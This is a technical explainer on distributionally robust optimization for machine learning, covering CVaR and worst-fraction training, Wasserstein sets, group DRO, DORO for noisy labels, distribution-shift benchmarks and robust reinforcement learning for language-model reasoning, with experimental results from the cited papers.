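If the losses have a heavy tail, a small $k$ can make the worst-case mean infinite, even though it seems attractive to someone worried about rare catastrophes. For a power law with a tail exponent of 1.25, the worst-case mean is finite only if $k$ is above 5. CVaR only requires the ordinary mean to be finite.

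When $\alpha$ is very small, a tiny group can also make predictions much worse for everyone else. Suppose 90% of outcomes scatter around 0 and 10% scatter equally widely around 10, and the model must predict one number for everyone. Minimizing the mean squared error gives 1. As $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, worst-fraction training moves the prediction to 5, halfway between the groups. Duchi and Namkoong prove that this happens even though the method isn't given group labels. The limit would still be 5 if the smaller group made up only 0.1% of cases.

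### The training algorithm

For large datasets, Duchi and Namkoong train with gradient descent, using weights that change at every step:

1. Calculate the current model's loss on every training case.
2. Search for the weights within the uncertainty set that give the highest weighted mean loss.
3. Use those weights to calculate the gradient, and adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Repeat, since the adjustment may have made other cases the hardest.

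If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as it is for linear models with the usual losses, the worst-case loss is convex too. Training then can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but this guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters.

Calculating every loss at every step is slow with millions of examples. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) applies the same steps to small random batches, which for CVaR means using only the hardest cases in each batch. The result is slightly biased because a small batch may not contain a truly hard case. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a batch of ten, the single hardest case is a tenth of the batch, so the calculation uses the worst 10% instead of the worst 5%.

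In experiments by Levy and colleagues, this bias was usually very small for batches larger than ten. Training with batches of 50 to 5,000 took 9 to 36 times less computation than training with the full data to come within 2% of the best training result. They also prove that the number of gradient calculations needed for CVaR grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Training on the worst 5% can therefore take about 20 times as many calculations as average-loss training for the same accuracy.

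### Two ways to choose the settings

Duchi and Namkoong call the lack of guidance on choosing the uncertainty set the most important limitation of their work. They offer two heuristics:

- **Split by outcome.** Sort the training cases by outcome, for example from the highest to the lowest crime rate, and divide them into five equal groups. Hold back 20% of each group and train models with different values of $k$ and $\rho$ on the rest. Choose the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-back group.
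- **Use a harder sample.** Collect a small dataset from a group on which the model does worse than average, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on it.

A comparison of the heuristics used simulated data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes varied with a hidden number between 0 and 1. Values near 0 were rare, and none of the 1,000 training examples had a value of exactly 0. Splitting by outcome gave a balanced but somewhat too cautious model. The other heuristic used 100 examples with a hidden value of 0.5 and gave a model that did well even at 0 and lost little average accuracy.

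That result is encouraging for anyone who can get data on moderately hard situations but not extreme ones. However, the simulated relation changed smoothly from 0.5 to 0, so a grid operator who tuned a model on ordinary heatwaves would have to assume that a record heatwave differs from them only in severity. Neither heuristic adds any guarantee beyond that of the chosen uncertainty set.

### Experiments

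Worst-fraction training changes little if one model is best for every kind of case. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model has the right form and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the ideal robust model is the same as the ideal average-loss model. With limited data, the robust estimate may be less precise. The method is more useful when a model has to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others.

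One of their simulations creates such a conflict. The outcome depends linearly on five inputs, but in the 5% of cases where the first input exceeds 1.645, the rule changes and adds the value of that input to the outcome. No linear model can fit both rules. With plenty of data, average-loss training would add 0.22 times the first input to the ordinary rule, while the fully robust compromise would add 0.5 times. Compared with average-loss training, the robust compromise reduces the error from 1.56 to 1 when the first input is 2 and the changed rule applies, but raises it from 0.22 to 0.5 when the first input is 1 and the ordinary rule applies. When the researchers trained on 2,000 examples, increasing $\rho$ from 0.001 to 4.5 lowered the loss at the 90th percentile and slightly raised the mean loss.

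In another simulation, they trained classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotated the rule that assigned the labels until it was reversed. Average-loss training did best under the original rule, and the most robust version ($k = 1.5$) did best after a large rotation. Since the robust models can't have learned the new rule from training on the old one, they probably did better because they made less confident predictions, which led to smaller losses when the rule reversed.

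#### Handwritten and typewritten digits

The researchers next trained classifiers to recognize digits on 60,000 handwritten images, after replacing between 0% and 10% of them with typewritten digits. The training data did not mark which images were typewritten. The table gives the error rates on new typewritten digits for average-loss training and for robust training with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 50$.

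| Typewritten share of training images | All digits, average-loss → robust | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% → 16.78% | 30.12% → 25.98% | 35.63% → 38.39% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% → 10.40% | 21.95% → 17.03% | 21.06% → 14.27% |
| 1% | 6.01% → 5.18% | 10.73% → 5.81% | 7.97% → 7.97% |
| 10% | 2.10% → 0.61% | 3.44% → 0.59% | 1.77% → 0.39% |

Robust training usually helped, and it lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Adding typewritten examples helped much more. Raising their share from 0.1% to 1% (from 6 to 60 images per digit) cut the error of average-loss training from 12.14% to 6.01%, while switching to robust training without adding examples cut it only to 10.40%. When the data contained no typewritten digits, robust training made little difference overall and did worse on the digit 6.

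Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 typewritten images, 1% of the number of handwritten ones, and measured the loss separately for each digit in each style. Robust training reduced the worst of these losses by 17.5–27% with a negligible effect on the average, but it improved accuracy only slightly. The logarithmic loss also depends on the classifier's confidence, so much of the improvement may have come from fewer confident mistakes.

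#### Crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong tested the method's effect on the largest errors by predicting violent crime rates in US communities from 122 characteristics. They split the 2,118 communities at random 50 times, each time training on 1,800 and testing on 318. As $\rho$ rose from 0.001 to 10, the median error increased slowly while the largest error fell. They also tested lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, which limit the size of a model's coefficients to prevent overfitting. The robust models had much smaller errors in the tail than these methods, and a similar or slightly higher median error.

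They also trained classifiers to recognize 120 dog breeds from 100 images of each. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. Accuracy on each model's hardest breed rose from 3% with average-loss training to 17% with robust training, and overall accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. The overall gain makes the result harder to interpret, because shifting weight to hard cases should normally lower average accuracy somewhat. The researchers suggest that a small $\rho$ also reduces overfitting, so reduced overfitting may explain part of the gain on hard breeds. Performance got worse when $\rho$ exceeded 10.

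Levy and colleagues found the expected tradeoff on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point and the average loss rose by up to 10%.

All these models were linear, although the digit and ImageNet classifiers used features from a pretrained neural network. The experiments don't show how the method works with deep networks or noisy labels. They also tested subgroups, breeds and unusual communities rather than catastrophes. The rarest group in the digit data, at 0.1%, was still ten times as common as a 1-in-10,000 event.

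### The statistical price

An estimate of the worst-case loss depends heavily on the few hardest cases in the sample, so it can need far more data than an ordinary mean. Duchi and Namkoong measure this by comparing the trained model's worst-case loss with the lowest that any model of the same kind could achieve. For losses between 0 and a maximum $M$, the gap shrinks with the number of examples $n$ at the rate

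$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. At $k = 2$ this is $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate in statistics, and at $k = 1.5$ it is $n^{-1/3}$. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as much data at $k = 2$ and 1,000 times as much at $k = 1.5$. They also prove that no other training method can do better for every possible distribution, apart from the logarithmic factors.

A model might have no loss except in a 1-in-10,000 event, when its loss is $M$. With $k = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the worst nearby distribution raises the event's probability to 2.6%, so the worst-case mean loss is $0.026M$. But a sample of 1,000 will probably miss the event, which makes the estimate zero and the error $0.026M$. With $k = 4$, the error would be only $0.0016M$. Using a set that gives more weight to rare events therefore increases the error when the sample misses one.

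These rates are for the most difficult distributions. Duchi and Namkoong show that for a fixed distribution, if the loss is smooth enough and the tail is not too heavy, the error in the model's parameters eventually shrinks at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, so confidence intervals can be calculated.

The guarantee for finite samples is too loose to serve as a safety certificate. With $k = 2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a million examples, it bounds the worst-case loss of a single fixed model to within about $0.42M$ of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The bound for a trained model is looser and exceeds $M$, so it is uninformative. Estimating the trained model's CVaR on held-out test data is more useful.

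The amount of data CVaR needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, as Levy and colleagues prove for bounded losses. A million examples contain 50,000 cases in the worst 5% but only 100 in the worst 0.01%. If $\alpha$ is set to the probability of a very rare event, the model therefore trains on very few cases.

Heavy tails make this worse. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study losses so heavy-tailed that their variance may be infinite. If the mean of $\ell^{1+\lambda}$ is finite for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the error shrinks in proportion to

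$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a faster rate in general. For a power law with a tail exponent of 1.25, one can take $\lambda = 0.2$. The rate is then $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

The choice of model can also become unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed an example in which adding or removing a single observation can change which of two models training selects, even though one truly has the lower CVaR. The probability of such a change shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a sample 1,000 times as large would reduce it only to about a quarter of its original value, ignoring logarithmic factors. An engineer can check for this instability by removing the few hardest training cases one at a time and seeing whether the chosen model changes.

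### What the guarantee covers

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the mean loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the cases. Nobody has to identify the subgroups in advance. If a model's CVaR at 5% is 2, its mean loss is at most 2 for elderly patients, night driving or any other subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. The limit also holds when conditions change, as long as no kind of case becomes more than 20 times as common as before.

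The guarantee covers some changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because each weight applies to an input together with its outcome. Suppose a grocery app fails to find eggs for 1% of egg orders. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the uncertainty set includes conditions in which the app fails for 20% of them, but not a panic in which most egg orders fail.

For an event with a probability $p$ below $\alpha$, the limit is weaker. If losses can't be negative,

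$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\text{event}]\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{p}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

Suppose an event has probability $p$, smaller than $\alpha$, and is grouped with other cases until the group makes up a share $\alpha$ of all cases. The group's mean loss is at most the CVaR, but the event could account for all of it. If losses are never negative, the mean loss in the event can therefore be as high as $\alpha/p$ times the CVaR. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $p = 0.0001$ and a CVaR of 2, this limit is 500 × 2 = 1,000. A model with a loss of 1,000 in the event and zero in every other case reaches the limit, because its CVaR at 5% is 0.0001 × 1,000/0.05 = 2. Someone who hears that a model has a low CVaR should therefore ask for $\alpha$ and compare it with the probability of the event that matters.

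The limit applies to the true CVaR, not to the value on the training data, which is usually too low because training has minimized it. The limit also doesn't guarantee a small loss. If the inputs carry no information about which days will be extreme, even the lowest achievable CVaR may be unacceptable.

Reweighting gives no protection against events outside the training distribution's support, because it leaves their probability at zero. This holds for every $k$ in Duchi and Namkoong's family, and *3D-Learning* (2026) identifies it as a limit on robustness when new conditions include cases that the training distribution rules out. In practice, training also gives no weight to events that are possible but missing from the sample.

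### Wasserstein sets: new cases near old ones

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, so an uncertainty set based on it can include distributions with cases slightly different from any in the training data. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst distributions in the two kinds of set and found those in the Wasserstein set more realistic.

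Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned this into a training method for neural networks. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving a training case $z_0$ to $z$, usually the squared distance between them, and let $\gamma$ be the price per unit of cost. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a training case $z_0$.
2. Use gradients to search for the nearby case $z$ that makes $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ as large as possible.
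3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on $z$, then return to step 1.

Suppose the loss rises by 2 for every degree added to an input temperature, and $\gamma = 2$. Moving the case by $d$ degrees raises the loss by $2d$ and incurs a penalty of $2d^2$, so the net gain, $2d-2d^2$, is largest at half a degree. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the new cases closer to the old ones.

If $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$ is the highest value found in step 2, the mean loss under any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training distribution is, with high probability, at most

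$$\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(z_i)+\text{a sampling error}$$

This certificate requires the search to find the true maximum. Sinha and colleagues can ensure this if the loss changes smoothly with the inputs and $\gamma$ is large, but a large $\gamma$ limits the protection to small or moderate changes. Finding the maximum can be computationally intractable for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that isn't smooth. Sinha and colleagues also warn that the sampling error may be too large for security-critical uses.

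Training with this method took 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training. On handwritten digits, the method kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. It matched or beat other defenses against changes too small for people to notice, but did worse than some of them against large changes.

The weakness of the Wasserstein guarantee for extreme events is that it limits the mean loss over all cases. Moving one case in 10,000 by ten standard deviations gives a mean squared distance of only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, so even a small uncertainty set can include such an event. But the event is still rare in the new distribution, so a limit of 2 on the mean loss would allow a loss of up to 20,000 in the event itself. Limiting that loss directly would require a set that includes a distribution made up entirely of such events, at a mean squared distance of about 100.

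Anyone using the method must also choose an outcome for each new input. Sinha and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the labels fixed in their digit experiments, since a slightly altered 8 is still an 8. Fixed labels make less sense for electricity demand. In the earlier example, where the records end at 35°C and 80 megawatts, the method might create a 37°C day and still label it 80 megawatts. This would teach the model that demand stops rising, which may be false. Letting the outcomes change as well would allow many possible demands at 37°C without showing which is right.

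The size of the set is another difficulty. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a set centered on the data and based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the limit of Duchi and Namkoong's family as $k$ approaches 1, can never contain the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. A Wasserstein set can, but it may have to be very large in problems with many variables.

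*Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (Ranjan, Park and Stellato, 2026) uses Wasserstein sets to tune optimization algorithms. Its guarantee extends to new problems of the same class within the chosen distance. For a ten-step algorithm, the distance its theorem requires shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/89}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so halving it would take about $6\times10^{26}$ times as much data. In their experiments, Ranjan and colleagues instead chose the distance by testing several values on held-back data. This is a sensible way to get good performance, but the chosen distance may be smaller than the theorem requires.

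Some newer methods use generative models to build the uncertainty set. *3D-Learning* uses a diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) proposes a set that doesn't restrict the support and that ordinary training techniques can handle. The robust model then learns from the worst cases the generator can produce, so engineers have to check whether those cases are realistic and whether the generator can produce the event they fear.

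## Checking whether worst-fraction training helps in practice

The experiments in which worst-fraction training did better used linear models, mostly on clean data. With deep networks and messier data, it often does no better than average-loss training and sometimes does worse. Three problems can cause this, each with its own symptoms and fix. If the network fits every training case, there are no hard cases left to upweight. If some labels are wrong, the hardest cases are often the mislabeled ones. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the worst distribution in the uncertainty set may look nothing like the one that actually occurs.

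### Networks that fit every training case

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested group DRO, which needs a group label on every training case. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest mean loss, so training minimizes that group's loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training. Training this way took less than 5% longer than average-loss training.

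The researchers chose three tasks in which a misleading cue gives the right answer most of the time:

- **Waterbirds:** The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- **CelebA:** The model has to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
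- **MultiNLI:** The model has to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. In only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs does the second sentence follow from the first despite containing such a word.

They started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further. With the usual settings, average-loss training classified at least 99.9% of the training cases correctly, even in the worst group. Its accuracy on new cases from the worst group was 60.0% for Waterbirds, 41.1% for CelebA and 65.7% for MultiNLI. The networks had fitted the few unusual training cases without learning a rule that worked for new ones. Group DRO could do little about this, because a model with no loss on any training case also has no loss on any group, however the groups are weighted.

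The remedy is stronger regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried regularizing with a penalty on large parameters, set to 10,000 times its default strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. They also tried early stopping, a form of regularization that ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives accuracy on new cases from the worst group, first for average-loss training and then for group DRO.

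| Settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |
| Best for each method | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% | 66.4% → 77.7% |

The middle rows overstate the benefit of group DRO because heavy regularization makes the baseline worse. A heavily regularized network can't fit everything, so average-loss training gives up accuracy on the smallest groups. The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses the best settings found for each method. There, group DRO still gained 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Waterbirds, in the first row, is an exception to the explanation, because group DRO gained 17 points with the usual settings even though both methods fitted the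 training data perfectly.

On images, sampling every group at the same rate achieved much of the gain without DRO, raising worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal sampling gave 64.8%, slightly worse than average-loss training.

Small groups are also easier to overfit. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test cases than on training cases for the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group and $C$ is a setting to tune. This made training concentrate more on small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

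These are large improvements, but the researchers knew in advance which cue was misleading and had labels for it. The smallest groups also made up about 1% of the data. Someone preparing for a 1-in-10,000 event may have few or no examples from which to form a group.

### Why the weights stop mattering

A later proof explains why reweighting can have no effect on the final model. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied a broad class of methods, including Group DRO and most other versions of DRO, that repeatedly assign weights to the training cases and reduce the weighted loss.

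The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training cases. Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training cases with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The outcome is 3 in both cases. With squared error, each case's gradient is a multiple of its inputs, so training can only reach parameters of the form

$$a\,(1,0,1)+b\,(0,1,1)$$

Only $a = b = 1$ fits both cases, which gives the parameters (1, 1, 2). If training fits both cases, it ends at these parameters whether the second case has 50% of the weight or 99%. The weights change only the steps training takes to reach them. Other parameters, such as (3, 3, 0), also fit both cases and make different predictions for new inputs, but training doesn't reach them under any choice of weights.

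An experiment confirmed this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They then proved a similar result for very wide neural networks trained with squared error. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted model's predictions and the average-loss model's shrinks to zero. Light regularization doesn't change this much, because the remaining difference is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss. Reweighting is therefore unlikely to help much if regularization barely raises the training loss.

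The proofs assume that training continues indefinitely, so they don't rule out the gains from early stopping. For wide networks without regularization, they also assume that every case's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR can fail to meet that condition because it gives easy cases no weight. Still, Zhai and colleagues cite earlier comparisons on real-world data in which robust methods usually failed to beat average-loss training, even with early stopping.

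The result depends on the training cases and the starting point rather than on how those cases are weighted, so they recommend collecting or generating more data, or starting from a model pretrained on a large dataset. Another option is to change the loss so that the classifier must separate small groups by a wider margin.

In *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that adding parameters to a simplified network lowered its loss under a shift that changes only the inputs, so making the network smaller isn't necessarily the answer. Averaging several independently trained models also lowered the loss. Engineers can therefore try averaging as a low-effort alternative to DRO, although the theory assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

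### Wrong labels among the hardest cases

If 1% of the training labels are wrong, an accurate model has its highest losses on those cases, because its correct predictions don't match the labels. Training on the worst 5% of cases then gives a fifth of the weight to wrong labels, and training on the worst 1% gives them all the weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *DORO* using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. CVaR and DRO with $k = 2$ were both less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training cases with the highest loss under average-loss training, retrained the model and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 cases. On the remaining data, both robust methods performed well and were stable.

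That alone doesn't show that the removed cases were errors, since some may have been correct but hard to predict. In a second, more direct test, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Average-loss training became only slightly less accurate, while both robust methods became much less accurate and less stable.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the most extreme losses before applying DRO:

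1. Calculate the model's loss on each case in a batch and sort the cases by loss.
2. Discard the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or another form of DRO to the rest, and adjust the model.
4. Repeat with a new batch. A case discarded once can count again later if its loss falls.

The algorithm rounds down the number of cases it discards, so with $\varepsilon$ = 1% it discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 100 cases.

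The main tests used CelebA and CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not. Each dataset had 16 overlapping groups, but the training methods didn't use the group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
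| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% ± 3.1 | 68.0% ± 2.1 |
| DRO, $k = 2$ | 67.8% ± 3.2 | 65.6% ± 1.5 |
| DRO, $k = 2$, with DORO | 68.3% ± 1.8 | 67.2% ± 2.5 |

DORO had a higher mean than the corresponding DRO method in every comparison, but only its improvement over CVaR on CelebA is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Plain CVaR did no better than average-loss training on CivilComments. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%.

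The choice of when to stop training mattered as much as the choice of method. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the data was 8.6 points for average-loss training, 21.5 for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR with DORO. For average accuracy, the figures were 0.7, 11.5 and 4.0. The researchers kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which meant the validation data needed group labels. None of the selection rules they tried without group labels worked well, including choosing the model with the lowest CVaR. The table therefore shows what the methods can achieve when group labels are available for choosing the model.

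The best setting for $\alpha$ also weakened the formal guarantee. In one series of tests on CelebA, DORO did best with $\alpha$ = 0.25, but the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. At that setting, the guarantee only limits that group's mean loss to about 31 times the CVaR (0.25/0.008).

#### Telling errors from extreme events

DORO can discard real catastrophes along with wrong labels, because both can produce a very high loss. Suppose a dataset of a million cases contains 5,000 wrong labels and 100 cases from a record heatwave. Discarding the hardest 1% removes 10,000 cases, which could easily include all 100 from the heatwave. Engineers should look at the highest-loss cases before discarding any. If a second instrument or an independent record confirms an extreme value, they can keep that case.

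The theory doesn't remove this difficulty. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the mean squared loss in the clean data, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest group's share. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's mean loss is at most the larger of two numbers. One is three times the CVaR that remains after discarding, and the other is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

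With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the second number is about $6\sigma$. But under any training method, the mean loss of a group with 5% of the cases is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{0.05}$, or about $4.5\sigma$. The theorem adds information only if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly a ninth of the smallest group's share, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the true share of bad data. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the theorem is therefore informative only if the data are nearly perfect.

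Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's theorems describe the model that minimizes its objective, but nobody has shown that the algorithm finds or even approximates that model. They also note that CVaR keeps the largest losses and drops the rest, which is the opposite of what robust statistics recommends for contaminated data.

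Their alternative separates the two problems. It first estimates what the clean data would have shown, and then protects against a shift away from that. They use a Wasserstein set in which the inputs can move but the labels can't. For linear models whose loss is convex and rises no faster than a fixed slope $\zeta$, minimizing the worst-case loss over this set is the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

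where $\rho$ is the size of the set and $\lVert w\rVert$ measures the size of the model's coefficients. The algorithm calculates the averages it needs with a method that resists outliers, so an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data can cause an error of at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves that bound.

This result is stronger than DORO's because it covers an algorithm that engineers can run. But it doesn't apply to deep networks, and it has the usual weakness of Wasserstein guarantees for rare events.

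### When the relation changes

Benchmarks of real changes between places and years show how often the uncertainty set fails to cover the change that occurs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 22 methods on tabular census and traffic data, using more than 86,000 combinations of method and settings. They used the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to separate the effect of new inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The table shows the results for their seven main examples. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the training conditions predicted its accuracy in the new ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

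| Data | Training → use | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed relation | Predictability ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
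| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift artificially, by changing the mix of ages. A changed relation was the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of training and new conditions where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that missing inputs are often responsible, as in the earlier example of education and employment. Photographs and text usually contain most of what a model needs to predict the label, so changed relations should be less common there.

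DRO's results varied greatly with the settings, and the ranking of methods differed from one shift to another. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2025 revision of the study (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), expanded the comparison to 45 methods, 172 pairs and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones in this comparison, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the shape or size of the uncertainty set. Namkoong, who helped develop worst-fraction training, is a co-author of both versions.

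This is strong evidence against expecting DRO to help by default on tabular data. It is weaker evidence about whether DRO helps in catastrophes, because the tests cover ordinary differences between places and years.

DRO can fail to help even when the real change lies inside the uncertainty set. Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Among college graduates in business jobs, 10% earn less than that in the training data and 60% do in the new region. These low earners have become six times as common, which is within the 20-fold limit of CVaR with $\alpha$ = 0.05. But training minimizes the loss on the worst distribution in the set, which might consist mainly of self-employed people with unpredictable incomes. The model then loses accuracy because it was trained for a change that didn't happen. CVaR still limits the loss under the real change, but an ordinary model may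 have a lower loss there.

Liu and colleagues found that a small validation set from the new conditions helped a lot. They also propose a way to decide where to collect more data. Engineers train one model on the old data and another on the new, giving more weight to inputs that occur in both datasets. They then fit a simple decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differ most. In a comparison of California and Puerto Rico, the predictions differed widely for college-educated people in business and educational jobs, so engineers could collect labels for that group first.

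Such labels become available only after a tail event has begun, so until then engineers have to rely on data from the most severe past events.

### Training problems in large networks

Worst-fraction training can also fail for computational reasons, even with clean labels and no change in the relation. The efficient algorithms of Levy and colleagues have guarantees for convex and bounded losses, but deep networks don't have such losses. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the ordinary loss grows roughly as $x^2$, where $x$ is the model's parameter, and its gradient has limited noise. With $k = 2$, the DRO objective grows as $x^4$, and the variance of its gradient grows without limit. A step size that works when losses are small can then overshoot badly when they are large.

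To fix this, Jin and colleagues propose dividing each step by the size of the gradient estimate, so that a few enormous losses can't cause an enormous step, and averaging the direction over recent batches. They prove that this leads to a point where the objective is nearly flat. Halving the remaining slope takes about 16 times as many gradient calculations. The proof doesn't show that the model is safe, because training can reach a nearly flat point and still produce a bad model. They also propose a smoothed version of CVaR for which ordinary gradient steps are enough.

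Batch size also limits how small $\alpha$ can usefully be. An engineer who sets $\alpha$ to 1 in 10,000 but uses batches of 1,000 is effectively training on about the worst 1 in 1,000. Levy and colleagues also designed an estimator that corrects for small batches, but in their experiments it was so noisy that simple batches with well-chosen settings worked better.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

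Researchers have recently applied DRO to the pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment of language models. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tested two versions on mathematical problems. In the standard method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely.

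If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 96% chance that four attempts will all fail. Giving the problem more weight doesn't help then, because the weight multiplies a training signal of zero. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 4% to 15%.

The researchers at Tencent grouped problems by how often the model had recently solved them within eight attempts, and updated the groups as the model improved. Their first method gave more weight to groups with a high mean loss, even if those groups were small. The second kept the weights equal but moved attempts from easy problems to those with the most uncertain results, without raising the average number of attempts. They tested each method separately on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The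 table shows the relative improvement over GRPO in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | More weight on hard groups | More attempts on hard groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.74% | 10.64% |
| 4 billion | 13.13% | 10.59% |
| 8 billion | 8.96% | 9.20% |

A relative gain of 10% would raise a score of 50% to 55%. The gains are consistent across model sizes, and nobody had to label the groups by hand. But the score is an average over benchmark problems, so it shows that training became more effective overall, not that the model's worst failures became rarer. A problem with a wrong reference answer could also look permanently hard and attract extra weight, the same difficulty DORO addresses.

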